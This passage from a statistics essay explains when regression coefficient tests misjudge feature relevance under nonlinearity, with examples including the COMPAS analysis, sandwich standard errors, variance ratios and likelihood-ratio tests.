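This is a single-index model with link function g. X_j is relevant if γ_j is not zero. The link function can have any shape, but the features must trade off against each other at a fixed rate. For example, if γ₁ is twice γ₂, one unit of X₁ always has the same effect as two units of X₂.

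The result also requires the features to have an elliptically symmetric distribution. *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs* (Eftekhari, Banerjee and Ritov, 2019) defines this as a distribution that looks the same from every direction after centring and a suitable linear rescaling. The best-known example is the multivariate normal. In every such distribution, the average of each feature at a given value of Z is a linear function of Z.

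That property is enough to find the coefficients. Fit the best line to g(Z) using Z alone, and call its intercept a and its slope c. The remainder, g(Z) − a − cZ, averages zero and is uncorrelated with Z. It is also uncorrelated with every X_k, because it depends only on Z and the average of X_k given Z is linear in Z. These are exactly the conditions that define the best linear approximation in all the features, so that approximation must be a + cZ. Therefore

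β_j = cγ_j for every feature, with c = Cov(g(Z), Z) / Var(Z)

If c is not zero, β_j is zero exactly when X_j is irrelevant, so the analyst can test relevance with a linear regression even though the true function is nonlinear. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) proves that the proportionality also holds for logistic regression and other methods that minimize a convex criterion. It also shows that tests of β_j = 0 remain valid in large samples once the analyst rescales the test statistic.

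If c is zero, however, every coefficient is zero and the regression misses all the relevant features. For normally distributed features, c is an average slope. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) uses Stein's lemma to show that c = E[g′(Z)] when Z is standard normal. A strictly increasing or strictly decreasing link always gives a nonzero c. An even link, which takes the same value at z and −z, gives zero because its slopes at z and −z are opposite. For g(z) = z², for example, c = E[2Z] = 0. A link can also give zero without being even. Bruna and Hsu give the example of g(z) = z³ − 3z, whose average slope is E[3Z² − 3] = 0 because Z² averages 1.

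The symmetry has to be about the mean of the index. If Z averaged 1 instead of 0, the link z² would give c = 2, and the regression would detect every relevant feature.

How much an analyst can rely on this result depends mostly on how the features are distributed. Eftekhari and colleagues acknowledge that elliptical symmetry may be too restrictive when nature determines the features, although researchers can sometimes design them to be normal, as in some radar and ultrasound applications. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, warn that least squares may fail to recover the proportions between the γ's if the average of the features given the index is not linear in the index, and they derive a limit on the error. However, Hall and Li found that this linearity often holds approximately when there are many features. Even then, the result still assumes a single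 index, and the function in Horel and Giesecke's simulation violates that assumption because no single weighted sum of the features determines X₁² + X₂X₃.

Prendergast and Garnham (2014), in *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency*, simulated a case in which both assumptions hold but c = 0. They drew ten independent standard normal features, only two of which entered the index, and set Y to the cosine of half the index plus a little noise. They measured the squared correlation between the true index and the combination of features fitted by least squares, which would be 1 for perfect recovery. Over 10,000 runs it averaged 0.22 with 50 observations and 0.21 with 500. The data still contained plenty of information about the index, because principal Hessian directions, a method that searches for directions in which μ curves, scored 0.82 with 50 observations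 and 0.99 with 500. If a sine replaces the cosine, that method cannot recover the index, whereas least squares recovered it almost perfectly from 100 observations.

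## When does a coefficient test flag a feature that does not matter?

A t-test flags the windows in the house example, although average use does not depend on them once the temperature is known. This happens only if the outcome and the irrelevant feature are both nonlinearly related to the other features.

### Two curves

Suppose X_j is irrelevant, and write Z for the other features. Then μ is a function of Z alone. Let h(Z) = E[X_j | Z] be the average of X_j at each value of Z, and split both functions into their best linear approximation in Z and a remainder:

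μ(Z) = linear part + μ_c(Z)

h(Z) = linear part + h_c(Z)

We call the remainders the curved parts, although they can also contain jumps and interactions among the other features. Each curved part has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every linear function of Z.

The formula for a single coefficient is β_j = Cov(μ, R_j) / Var(R_j), where R_j is X_j minus its best linear prediction from Z. That prediction is also the linear part of h, so

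R_j = [X_j − h(Z)] + h_c(Z)

The bracket averages zero at every value of Z, so it is uncorrelated with μ(Z). The linear part of μ is uncorrelated with h_c. Only the two curved parts remain:

β_j = Cov(μ_c, h_c) / Var(R_j)

In the house example, Z is the temperature and h is the probability that the windows are shut. Neither function has a linear trend, so the curved part of each is its deviation from its average, which is 13.33 kWh for energy and 0.5 for h.

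| Day | μ | μ_c | h | h_c | μ_c × h_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 15 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Mild | 10 | −3.33 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.67 |
| Hot | 15 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The products average 0.833, and dividing by Var(R₂) = 0.25 gives β₂ = 3.33.

An irrelevant feature therefore has a zero coefficient if either function is linear, or if both are curved but their curved parts are uncorrelated. For example, if Z is standard normal, μ = Z² and h = Z³, then β_j is zero because μ takes the same value at z and −z, while h takes opposite values.

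β_j can't be zero by luck when Z is a single feature and each function bends in only one direction. Suppose both are strictly convex, meaning that their slopes keep increasing. Then μ_c is positive at low values of Z, negative in the middle and positive at high values, changing sign at two points, p and q. Since h is convex, subtracting the straight line that meets it at p and q leaves a difference that is also positive outside these points and negative between them, so its product with μ_c is never negative. Subtracting a line from h doesn't change its covariance with μ_c, so that covariance, and therefore β_j, is positive. The same argument gives a positive coefficient if both functions are concave and a negative one if they bend in opposite directions.

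If an outcome and an irrelevant feature both level off with age, a regression that adjusts for age with a straight line will give the irrelevant feature a positive coefficient. Neither curve has to change direction like that of electricity use, which falls and then rises as temperature increases.

### A stand-in for a missing square

The next example has one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, and the regression gets them the wrong way round. Let X₁ be standard normal and let

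X₂ = X₁² + U, and Y = X₁² + noise

where U and the noise are normal, independent of X₁ and of each other, with variances 2 and 1. Once X₁ is known, X₂ adds only U, which has nothing to do with Y. X₂ is therefore irrelevant, even in the strict sense of full independence.

The analyst regresses Y on X₁ and X₂. When X₂ is the feature under test, both curved parts are X₁² − 1, which has variance 2. The leftover part of X₂ has variance 2 + 2 = 4, so β₂ = 2/4 = 0.5. The coefficient on X₁ is zero because X₁ is uncorrelated with both X₁² and X₂.

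In large samples, the classical standard error of the estimate of β₂ is about 0.71/√n, and the sandwich standard error is about 1.12/√n. Dividing 0.5 by each gives typical t-values of about 0.71√n and 0.45√n.

| Observations | Typical t for X₂, classical | Typical t for X₂, sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 45 |

The sandwich estimator gives a more accurate standard error, but it cannot prevent the test from falsely flagging X₂, because β₂ is not zero. More data makes this error more likely. With 10,000 observations, an analyst would be practically certain to find X₂ significant, while her chance of finding X₁ significant with the sandwich estimator would stay near 5 percent.

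The regression uses X₂ because X₂ is a noisy measurement of X₁², which the linear model has no other way to include. A linear model with X₁ alone has a mean squared error of 3, and adding X₂ lowers it to 2. An analyst who compared the two linear models on new data would also find this improvement and again conclude that X₂ matters. But the best predictor based on X₁ alone has an error of 1, the variance of the noise, and X₂ cannot lower it.

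She would not see the problem in a table of correlations either. X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, as are the temperature and the windows, so she might think she could test X₂ without considering X₁.

### How much curvature does it take?

Epidemiologists face this problem when they adjust for a confounder, a variable related to both the suspected cause and the outcome. If the adjustment is incomplete, the coefficient of the suspected cause includes part of the confounder's effect, a bias called residual confounding. This can happen when the confounder's effect is curved but the model adjusts for it with a straight line.

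Suppose a researcher wants to know whether coffee affects blood pressure and adjusts for age. Coffee has no effect, but older people drink more of it and have higher blood pressure, and both relationships bend upwards. Age is normally distributed, and a linear term in age explains 25 percent of the variance in coffee drinking and 25 percent of the variance in blood pressure. A quadratic term produces the bend in each relationship, and independent normal noise accounts for the rest of the variance. The table shows how often a t-test would find coffee significant at the 5 percent level, calculated from the large-sample distribution of the estimate.

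| People in the study | Each bend explains 1% of the variance | Each bend explains 5% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 27% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 99% | over 99% |

Slight curvature in the true function has little effect on a coefficient test in a study of 1,000 people, but in a study of 100,000 it makes the test almost certain to flag a feature that does not matter. This error is therefore more likely in large administrative datasets than in small surveys, even if the relationships in them are no more curved.

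With a single confounder, the researcher has a good chance of noticing the bend first. After linear adjustment for Z, the correlation between Y and an irrelevant X_j is a product of three numbers:

Corr(μ_c, h_c) × √(Var(μ_c) / Var(leftover Y)) × √(Var(h_c) / Var(R_j))

The second factor is the correlation between Y and its curved part after the same adjustment. Since the other two factors are at most 1 in size, the false correlation can't exceed this one and is usually much smaller. In the study of 1,000 people with bends of 1 percent, a squared age term would have a typical t-value of 3.7, compared with 0.4 for coffee. But with twenty confounders, the curved part of μ could consist of many small bends and interactions, each hard to detect, and their contributions to the false coefficient could add up.

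Researchers often divide a confounder into categories instead, such as age groups. This can approximate a curve, but it treats everyone within a category as the same age. The derivation above still holds if category averages replace the linear parts. A false flag then requires both Y and X_j to vary with age within the categories, and linear relationships with age are enough for that.

For example, let age be uniformly distributed, and let X_j and Y each equal age plus independent normal noise with the same variance as age. A researcher who adjusts for age with a straight line would avoid the problem, because both relationships are linear. If she instead cuts age into equal groups, then with 1,000 people she would find the irrelevant feature X_j significant almost always with two groups, about 89 percent of the time with three, 23 percent with five and 6 percent with ten.

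Whether this is a false flag depends on what she recorded, though the regression output is the same either way. If her data contain exact ages, X_j is irrelevant and grouping the ages caused the false flag. If they contain only the age groups, X_j is relevant given the other features, because it provides information about a person's age within the group.

### Race and age in the COMPAS regression

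In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published a widely read analysis of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica had obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It argued that COMPAS treats Black defendants unfairly, based partly on a regression that gave race a highly significant coefficient. The analysis's treatment of age became a point of dispute.

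In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression modelled the log-odds that a defendant's score was medium or high (5 to 10) rather than low (1 to 4) as a linear function of the features. The features were race, sex, age group (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

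The coefficient for Black defendants, compared with white ones, was 0.477 with a standard error of 0.069, a ratio of 6.9. ProPublica summarised this as Black defendants being 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other features. The 45 percent figure matches the model's prediction for a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence. His predicted probability of a higher score is about 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. For a separate score that predicts violent crime, the coefficient was 0.659 with a standard error of 0.108.

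Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, objected that these age groups were too broad. COMPAS is proprietary, so they tried to work out from the data how it uses age. They reasoned that someone with no criminal history, arrested for the first time at their current age, should have the lowest possible score for that age. The lowest scores at each age formed a smooth curve. For the general score, before conversion to the 1–10 scale, the curve falls by 0.056 per year up to age 33, by 0.033 per year until about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. For the violent score, it falls by 0.205 per year up to about 22 and much more slowly afterwards.

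If this is right, age matters a good deal within ProPublica's age groups. The general score falls by almost 0.9 between the ages of 25 and 45, and the violent score falls by about 0.9 between 18 and 24. For comparison, when Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve and predicted the rest from criminal history, their typical errors were around 0.5 for both scores. Black defendants in the data also tended to be younger than white ones. If that holds within the age groups, the race coefficient picks up some of the effect of age. The algebra for logistic regression differs from that for least squares, but the mechanism is the same. Rudin and colleagues concluded that race could easily appear significant whether or not COMPAS uses race or proxies for it.

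In a preprint, Rudin and colleagues (2018) wrote that ProPublica had "assumed linearity in age", but ProPublica's published table shows that it used three age groups. The final version of the paper describes these correctly. Rudin and colleagues also reran the regression on slightly different data, still with the three groups, and got a race coefficient of 0.521 with a standard error of 0.073. This confirms ProPublica's arithmetic but doesn't show what the race coefficient would be with a better adjustment for age.

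Their main evidence on that question is a comparison of prediction errors with and without race as a feature. They subtracted the age curve from each defendant's score and predicted the remainder with four methods, from linear regression to boosted decision trees. For the general score, including race lowered the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 with linear regression and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosting. They judged that race did not improve accuracy and hypothesized that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly, given age and criminal history.

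"At most weakly" is a fair description, but it does not mean that race is irrelevant. Including race lowered the error by 1.7 to 3.2 percent in all eight comparisons, four for each score. A reduction from 0.573 to 0.562 removes about 4 percent of the remaining variance. In a linear regression on several thousand people, a feature that did this would have a t-value above 10. The comparison therefore suggests that any dependence on race is small, but it does not show whether the coefficient would still be significant after properly adjusting for age.

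Other analyses of the scores suggest the same conclusion. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) considered only defendants who did not reoffend and gave age a single linear coefficient in a logistic regression. Race was still significant after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the charge. The bend in the age curve might explain some of that result, but differences in age within broad groups can't. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied a class of models that predict COMPAS scores about equally well and measured how much each model's error grew when they shuffled race and sex among the defendants. The increase ranged from nothing to 56 percent, which they interpret as race and sex playing somewhere between no role and a modest one.

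ProPublica had already responded to a complaint about misspecification from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, though that complaint was not about age. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica explained that the regression was meant to identify a possible relationship between race and high scores, not to predict who would reoffend. It added that age, sex, criminal history and even later offences could not explain the racial gap in high scores. But the model includes age as three groups and the number of prior offences as a straight line, so the regression can only show that these features fail to explain the gap in those forms.

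ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues do not dispute this gap, but they note that a simple model using only age would be just as unfair by this measure.

Northpointe's reply gave the age analysis some support. The company's practitioner guide presents the violent score as a weighted sum that is linear in age. In the rejoinder *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote Northpointe as calling this "a clearly informal description" and saying that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. They take this to mean that COMPAS may well transform age nonlinearly.

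Even a perfect adjustment for age would not show whether COMPAS uses race. The score also depends on questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, which are missing from the public data. Rudin and colleagues expect these answers to be strongly correlated with race. If they are, race helps predict the score even after accounting for the features in the public data, because it carries information about the missing answers. This would be true even if COMPAS never uses race. A significant race coefficient could then come from the missing answers, an inadequate adjustment for age, or both, and the coefficient alone can't show which.

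### When an irrelevant feature is safe

An analyst can rule out this kind of false flag without knowing anything about μ if E[X_j | Z] is a linear function of the other features. Its curved part h_c is then zero, so the formula gives β_j = 0 for every irrelevant X_j. E[X_j | Z] is linear when all the features are jointly normal. It is also linear when Z is a single categorical feature and the model has a separate coefficient for each category, because any function of the category is then linear in those terms.

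Random assignment is the most reliable way to get this protection. If every patient in a trial has the same chance of receiving a drug, E[X_j | Z] is constant. A drug that does nothing then has a population coefficient of zero, even if the researcher adjusts for age, weight and prior illness with straight lines and none of the three relationships is linear. Rosenblum and van der Laan (2009) proved that tests based on many common regression models, including some nonlinear ones, keep the correct size in large trials even if the model is misspecified, as long as the researcher uses sandwich standard errors. Their null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect on the average outcome at any level of the other features, which is mean independence. For linear regression, Gao and Ding find that sandwich standard errors are accurate in large randomized experiments when the researcher adjusts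 for the other features without interactions. If she treats those features as fixed instead of random, the standard errors can be too large but not too small.

Random assignment alone does not prevent a false flag, though. The household chooses at random which days to shut the windows, but with a probability that is a curved function of temperature. A trial could have the same problem if it gave the drug to three quarters of the youngest and oldest patients and a quarter of those in between. The researcher would need to adjust for these age groups, since a linear adjustment for age would not be enough.

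Dropout after the assignment can also remove this protection. If the drug's side effects make middle-aged patients more likely to drop out, the treated share among the remaining patients will be a curved function of age. A linear adjustment for age could then give a useless drug a nonzero coefficient.

Without random assignment, the analyst can still check whether E[X_j | Z] looks linear, using only the features. She can plot X_j against each of the others, or test whether their squares and products help predict it. In the example with X₂ = X₁² + U, a scatterplot of X₂ against X₁ would show a clear parabola even though their correlation is zero. With many features she could easily miss a curve, which is one reason to use methods that estimate both μ and E[X_j | Z] flexibly.

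## Is the t-test's error rate right for the hypothesis it does test?

The t-test tests whether β_j is zero, not whether feature j is relevant, and it can also have the wrong error rate for that hypothesis. If the true function is nonlinear, a 5 percent test that uses the classical standard error may reject in more or fewer than 5 percent of samples when β_j is zero, even if the noise has constant variance. More data does not correct this.

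### A slope that varies without noise

Let Y be X², with no noise, and let X be uniform between 0 and 1. The best linear approximation is X − 1/6, so the population slope is 1. An analyst who draws the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 gets a slope of 0.8, and one who draws 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 gets 1.2. The slopes differ, even without noise, because the curve is steeper at larger values of X. If Y were a linear function of X, both analysts would get the same line.

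Textbook theory treats the features as fixed and blames all the variation in the estimates on noise. Buja and colleagues show that random features and nonlinearity together create variation of their own. To measure it, combine the nonlinearity and the noise into the population residual, δ = Y − β′X = η(X) + ε. As before, R_j is the part of X_j that the other features do not linearly predict, and R_i is its value for observation i. The estimated coefficient is ΣR_iY_i / ΣR_i², and substituting β′X + δ for Y gives

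estimate − β_j ≈ ΣR_iδ_i / ΣR_i²

(The formula is exact if R_i comes from a regression within the sample, and the difference is negligible in large samples.) The products R_iδ_i are independent of each other and average zero, because δ is uncorrelated with every feature. Their sum therefore has variance n·E[R_j²δ²], while the denominator is close to n·E[R_j²]. So in large samples

true variance = E[R_j²δ²] / (n·E[R_j²]²)

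The classical formula converges to something else:

classical variance = E[δ²] / (n·E[R_j²])

The two agree if δ² is uncorrelated with R_j², because E[R_j²δ²] then equals E[R_j²]·E[δ²]. The classical formula includes the nonlinearity, but treats it as noise with the same variance everywhere.

The sandwich estimator replaces the expectations in the true variance with sums over the data. If e_i is the residual of observation i, the squared standard error is

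ΣR_i²e_i² / (ΣR_i²)²

For all the coefficients at once, the formula is (X′X)⁻¹(X′DX)(X′X)⁻¹, where X is now the table of feature values and D is a diagonal matrix of squared residuals. It is called the sandwich estimator because X′DX sits between two copies of (X′X)⁻¹. A single squared residual is a poor guide to the typical error at that point, but the formula averages over many of them, and the average converges. This derivation does not require μ to be linear. Buja and colleagues regret that the estimator became known as "heteroskedasticity-consistent", because the name suggests that it only handles unequal noise variance.

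### The variance ratio

Dividing the true variance by the classical one gives the variance ratio:

V_j = E[R_j²δ²] / (E[R_j²]·E[δ²])

The ratio exceeds 1 when the model's errors are largest where X_j is far from its linear prediction, since observations there have the most influence on the coefficient. If the errors are largest near R_j = 0, the ratio is below 1 and the classical test rejects a true null hypothesis too rarely. For a test with a nominal size of 5 percent, the consequences in large samples are as follows.

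| Variance ratio | True standard error ÷ classical | Rejections when β_j = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 17% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 33% |

Buja and colleagues prove that the ratio can take any value from zero to infinity if R_j is unbounded and can come arbitrarily close to zero. They expect ratios above 1 to be more common in practice, because a curve usually departs furthest from its best-fitting line at the ends of the range. If R_j is bounded, V_j cannot exceed the largest possible value of R_j² divided by the average of R_j². That limit is 3 if R_j is uniform and centred on zero. If R_j takes only two values, c and −c, then R_j² is constant and V_j is exactly 1.

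The windows in the house example are such a feature, with R₂ equal to 0.5 or −0.5. The ratio for temperature also happens to be 1, because the squared nonlinearity averages 2.78 both on mild days and on cold and hot days. Both printed standard errors are therefore right in large samples, even though the model is badly wrong. The t-tests of β_j = 0 then have the correct error rate, but they can still mislead the analyst about both features.

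### The square function

For noiseless Y = X² on (0, 1), R_j is U = X − 1/2 and δ is U² − 1/12. The residual is 1/6 at either end of the range and −1/12 in the middle, so it is twice as large where it affects the slope most. The three expectations are

- E[R_j²] = 1/12
- E[δ²] = 1/180
- E[R_j²δ²] = 11/15,120

and the variance ratio is 11/7, or about 1.57. The classical standard error is too small by a fifth. A nominal 5 percent test of the true slope, which is 1, would reject in about 11.8 percent of large samples. If the outcome were X² − X instead, the population slope would be zero and δ would be unchanged, so the ordinary printed t-test would reject β = 0 at this same rate.

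Teng and Yuan (2020) ran this experiment in *Inject Machine Learning into Significance Test for Misspecified Linear Models*. They drew 1,000 datasets of 100 observations, tested the true slope as the null hypothesis in each, and repeated this six times. The classical test rejected in 12.63 percent of datasets (± 1.37 points), which agrees with the calculation. The 7.63 percent error rate given in their introduction is the excess over the nominal 5 percent.

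The error rate depends on the distribution of X as much as on the curve. If X is standard normal instead of uniform, the ratio for noiseless Y = X² is 5, and the test rejects a true slope 38 percent of the time in large samples. Noise with constant variance moves the rate back toward 5 percent, because V_j is an average of the ratios for the noise and the nonlinearity, weighted by their shares of E[δ²]. In the uniform example, adding noise with the same variance as the nonlinearity (a standard deviation of 0.075) lowers the rejection rate from 11.8 to 8.4 percent. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the rate is almost exactly 5 percent. Nonlinearity therefore distorts the error rate noticeably only when it accounts for a substantial share of the variance the linear model leaves unexplained.

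Teng and Yuan propose a correction that uses machine learning:

1. Split the data at random into a training set of 70 observations and a validation set of 30.
2. Fit a flexible model to the training set and compute the best linear approximation of that fitted model.
3. Measure the model's errors on the validation set, work out how they would change the linear coefficients, and add that change.
4. Compute a standard error from the spread of these changes, using a formula of the sandwich type.

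One version uses a neural network in the second step and another uses a linear model. With the linear version, the test rejected the true slope in 7.15 percent of datasets (2.15 percent in the introduction's terms). That is much closer to 5 percent, but the average standard error for the slope was 0.0604, compared with a true standard error of about 0.032 for an ordinary regression on all 100 observations.

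This precision is lost because the training fit cancels out of the final estimate when the fitted model is a line and the variances and covariances of the features come from the validation set, as the method allows. The estimate then comes from an ordinary regression on the 30 validation observations, with a sandwich standard error. Theory gives 0.059 for such a regression, close to the reported 0.0604. The analyst could instead fit the regression to all 100 observations and use a sandwich standard error.

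Teng and Yuan did not compare their test with that one. They argue against it because least squares is biased in finite samples when the true function is curved. However, the bias they detected was only −0.0048, in the intercept with 20 observations, and they could not distinguish the slope's bias from zero. The neural network version has more potential, because a network that learned the curve exactly would leave no errors to correct, and its standard error would fall towards zero. They used 50,000 extra values of X without outcomes to compute the network's linear approximation, but the average standard error for the slope was still 0.0593, so the network barely helped on this problem.

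### The eight-feature simulation

The variance ratio also explains the error rates in the simulation by Horel and Giesecke, where the t-test missed six relevant features. The noise there is negligible, so δ is essentially the sum of the curved terms. Because the features are independent, only the term that contains X_j can make δ² depend on X_j². For X₁, that term alone has a ratio of 11/7, as in the last example, but it accounts for only a quarter of the variance of δ, so the other terms lower the ratio to 1.14.

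| Feature | Variance ratio | Predicted rejection rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.14 | 6.7% | 7% |
| X₂ | 1.25 | 8.0% | 7% |
| X₃ | 1.25 | 8.0% | 6% |
| X₄ | 1.03 | 5.3% | 5% |
| X₅ | 1.32 | 8.8% | 10% |
| X₆ | 1.32 | 8.8% | 7% |
| X₈ | 1.00 | 5.0% | 4% |

With 250 datasets, an observed rate can easily differ from the true one by two or three percentage points, so the predictions fit well. For X₁ to X₆ together, the test rejected about 105 times in 1,500 attempts. The variance ratios predict 114 rejections, and a test with the correct size would produce 75. Each dataset had 100,000 observations, so even a large sample does little to correct the error rate.

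All the extra rejections are for features that matter. Rejecting β₅ = 0 is an error about the coefficient, but an analyst who concluded that X₅ is relevant would be right. The test of the irrelevant feature X₈ has the correct error rate because X₈ is independent of the other features and the noise, and therefore of δ.

### Homelessness in Los Angeles

In real data, the analyst can estimate the variance ratio by comparing the two standard errors. Buja and colleagues did this for all six features in their Los Angeles homelessness regression.

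| Feature | t, classical | t, sandwich | Estimated variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | −0.98 | −1.70 | 0.32 |
| Vacant property (%) | 5.14 | 3.40 | 2.07 |
| Minority residents (%) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Residential use (%) | −0.29 | −0.45 | 0.41 |
| Commercial use (%) | 2.70 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| Industrial use (%) | 2.82 | 1.53 | 3.29 |

With the sandwich standard error, the t-values for industrial and commercial use fall below the 1.96 significance cut-off. Those for income and residential use move away from zero, but neither becomes significant in a two-sided test. The sandwich standard error can thus be larger than the usual one for some coefficients and smaller for others in the same regression, so an analyst can't correct the table by making every standard error larger.

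These ratios are estimates, so Buja and colleagues test whether each differs from 1 by more than chance. They shuffle the squared residuals relative to the squared values of R_j, recompute the ratio, and repeat this 10,000 times. The observed ratio is significant if it lies outside the middle 95 percent of the shuffled ones. By this test, the classical standard error is too small for industrial use and too large for income and residential use. For commercial use, that middle range is 0.58 to 2.92, so the observed 2.05 could be chance. This only weakly supports the classical t-value of 2.70, because with a range this wide the test could easily miss a true ratio of 2.

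We can't tell from a significant ratio whether nonlinearity or unequal noise variance caused it. Long tails in the features clearly contribute, though. When Buja and colleagues replaced each feature with its rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the sandwich and classical standard errors agreed to within 7 percent for every feature. In their second dataset, on Boston house prices, the same step reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

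Using ranks also changed the coefficients. Median income now had a sandwich t-value of −4.06, while industrial use had 0.74. Using ranks replaces one linear approximation with another, and income has a clear linear trend only with ranks. The analyst could not have learned from any choice of standard error that income would become one of the two strongest features on a different scale.

### Small samples and outliers

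The sandwich standard error is valid in large samples, but in small ones it tends to be too small. Least squares pulls the fitted line towards each observation, so the residuals e_i are on average smaller than the population residuals δ_i. The pull is strongest for observations with unusual features, which also count most in the sandwich formula. Statisticians measure it by the leverage h_i, which lies between 0 and 1 and averages p/n for a model with p coefficients. Software offers several corrections:

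- HC0 is White's original formula, with no correction.
- HC1 multiplies the estimated variance by n/(n − p).
- HC2 divides each squared residual by 1 − h_i, which would be exactly right if the model were linear with constant noise variance.
- HC3 uses the error each observation would have if the analyst fitted the model without it. This amounts to dividing the squared residual by (1 − h_i)².

With 20 observations evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and a single feature, the leverage is about 0.19 at the ends and 0.05 in the middle. HC1 raises the whole variance by 11 percent. HC2 raises the squared residuals by 23 percent at the ends and 5 percent in the middle, and HC3 raises them by 51 and 11 percent. HC3 therefore always gives a larger standard error than HC2, and HC2 always gives a larger standard error than HC0. With 100 observations, even HC3 adds less than 10 percent at the ends. The sandwich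 t-values for Los Angeles use HC2.

Even with these corrections, the sandwich estimator is still imprecise. Buja and colleagues cite Kauermann and Carroll's result that it is less efficient than the classical formula when the linear model is correct. It is also more sensitive to outliers, because it multiplies squared residuals by squared feature values, so a few observations that are extreme in both can dominate the sum. Regression methods that resist outliers do not necessarily help. When Buja and colleagues applied such a method to the Los Angeles data, the software's standard error for vacant property was less than a third of the one from the pairs bootstrap, which resamples whole observations.

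### Fixed and random features

So far, a new sample has meant new values of the features. In a laboratory experiment, a researcher might instead use the same ten doses each time. Nonlinearity then does not add to the variation of the estimated slope. For example, if Y is exactly X² and the values of X are fixed, the estimated slope is the same in every sample.

When the features are fixed and the noise has constant variance, the classical test errs in the other direction, rejecting a true null hypothesis less than 5 percent of the time. The true variance of the estimate then depends only on the noise, but the classical formula also includes the nonlinearity, so the standard error is too large. The sandwich standard error is too large for the same reason. The hypothesis also changes, because the test is now about the best linear approximation at these particular feature values.

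Kuchibhotla and colleagues explain why the analyst can't simply remove the excess. With fixed features, each outcome comes from its own distribution with an unknown mean, and she sees only one draw from each, so she can't tell how much of a residual is noise and how much is nonlinearity. In general, she can only find a standard error that is too large on average. But if the noise variance changes smoothly with the features, she can estimate it with a flexible method and recover the right standard error.

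Experiments often mix the two cases by randomly assigning a treatment to a fixed group of participants. Gao and Ding simulated one with 1,000 participants, half of them treated, and a single normally distributed feature x. The average outcome was 3 + 2x² with treatment and 2 + x³ without it. They regressed the outcome on the treatment and x, with and without an interaction that lets the slope on x differ between the groups. The last column shows how often a 5 percent test with the sandwich standard error would reject the true average effect.

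| Regression | Values of x | True standard error | Sandwich | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | redrawn | 0.202 | 0.201 | 5.2% |
| No interaction | fixed | 0.108 | 0.144 | 1.2% |
| Interaction | redrawn | 0.202 | 0.177 | 8.5% |
| Interaction | fixed | 0.108 | 0.141 | 1.3% |

When x stays fixed, the sandwich standard error is about a third too large, which makes false rejections less likely but reduces power. It is too small only in the interacted regression with redrawn x. In that regression, the coefficient on the treatment is the estimated effect at the sample average of x, and the sandwich formula treats that average as the population average. Gao and Ding correct this by adding a term to the squared standard error. The term is the squared difference between the two groups' slopes, times the variance of x, divided by n. The best-fitting slopes in the simulation are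 0 with treatment and 3 without, so the term is about 9/1,000. Adding it raises the standard error from 0.177 to 0.201 and lowers the rejection rate to 5.2 percent.

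## What happens to the likelihood-ratio test?

The likelihood-ratio test can have the same problems. It compares two fitted models without using a standard error, but its cut-off of 3.84 relies on the same assumptions as the classical standard error.

### Where the cut-off comes from

Let LR be the test statistic, twice the gain in maximized log-likelihood from adding the feature. Suppose the model has one coefficient, θ, whose true value is zero. With many observations, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola around its peak at the estimate θ̂. The peak is therefore about ½nHθ̂² higher than the value at zero, where H is the average curvature per observation, and doubling this gives

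LR ≈ nHθ̂²

If the model is correct, θ̂ is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 1/(nH). LR is then the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 1.96² = 3.84 in 5 percent of samples. If the model has other coefficients, H is the curvature that remains when we refit them for each value of θ.

This result is known as Wilks' theorem. *A note on likelihood ratio tests for models with latent variables* summarizes the general version, in which the degrees of freedom equal the number of extra free parameters in the larger model. The theorem assumes that the smaller model is true, which *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019) states explicitly as its null hypothesis.

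### The t-test on another scale

For a linear model with normal noise, the maximized log-likelihood depends on the data only through the residual sum of squares, RSS. It equals −(n/2)·[log(2π·RSS/n) + 1], so

LR = n·log(RSS without the feature / RSS with it)

The squared classical t-value compares the same two sums. It is the increase in RSS from dropping the feature, divided by RSS/(n − p) in the larger model, where p counts all the coefficients including the intercept. The ratio of the two sums is therefore 1 + t²/(n − p), and

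LR = n·log(1 + t²/(n − p))

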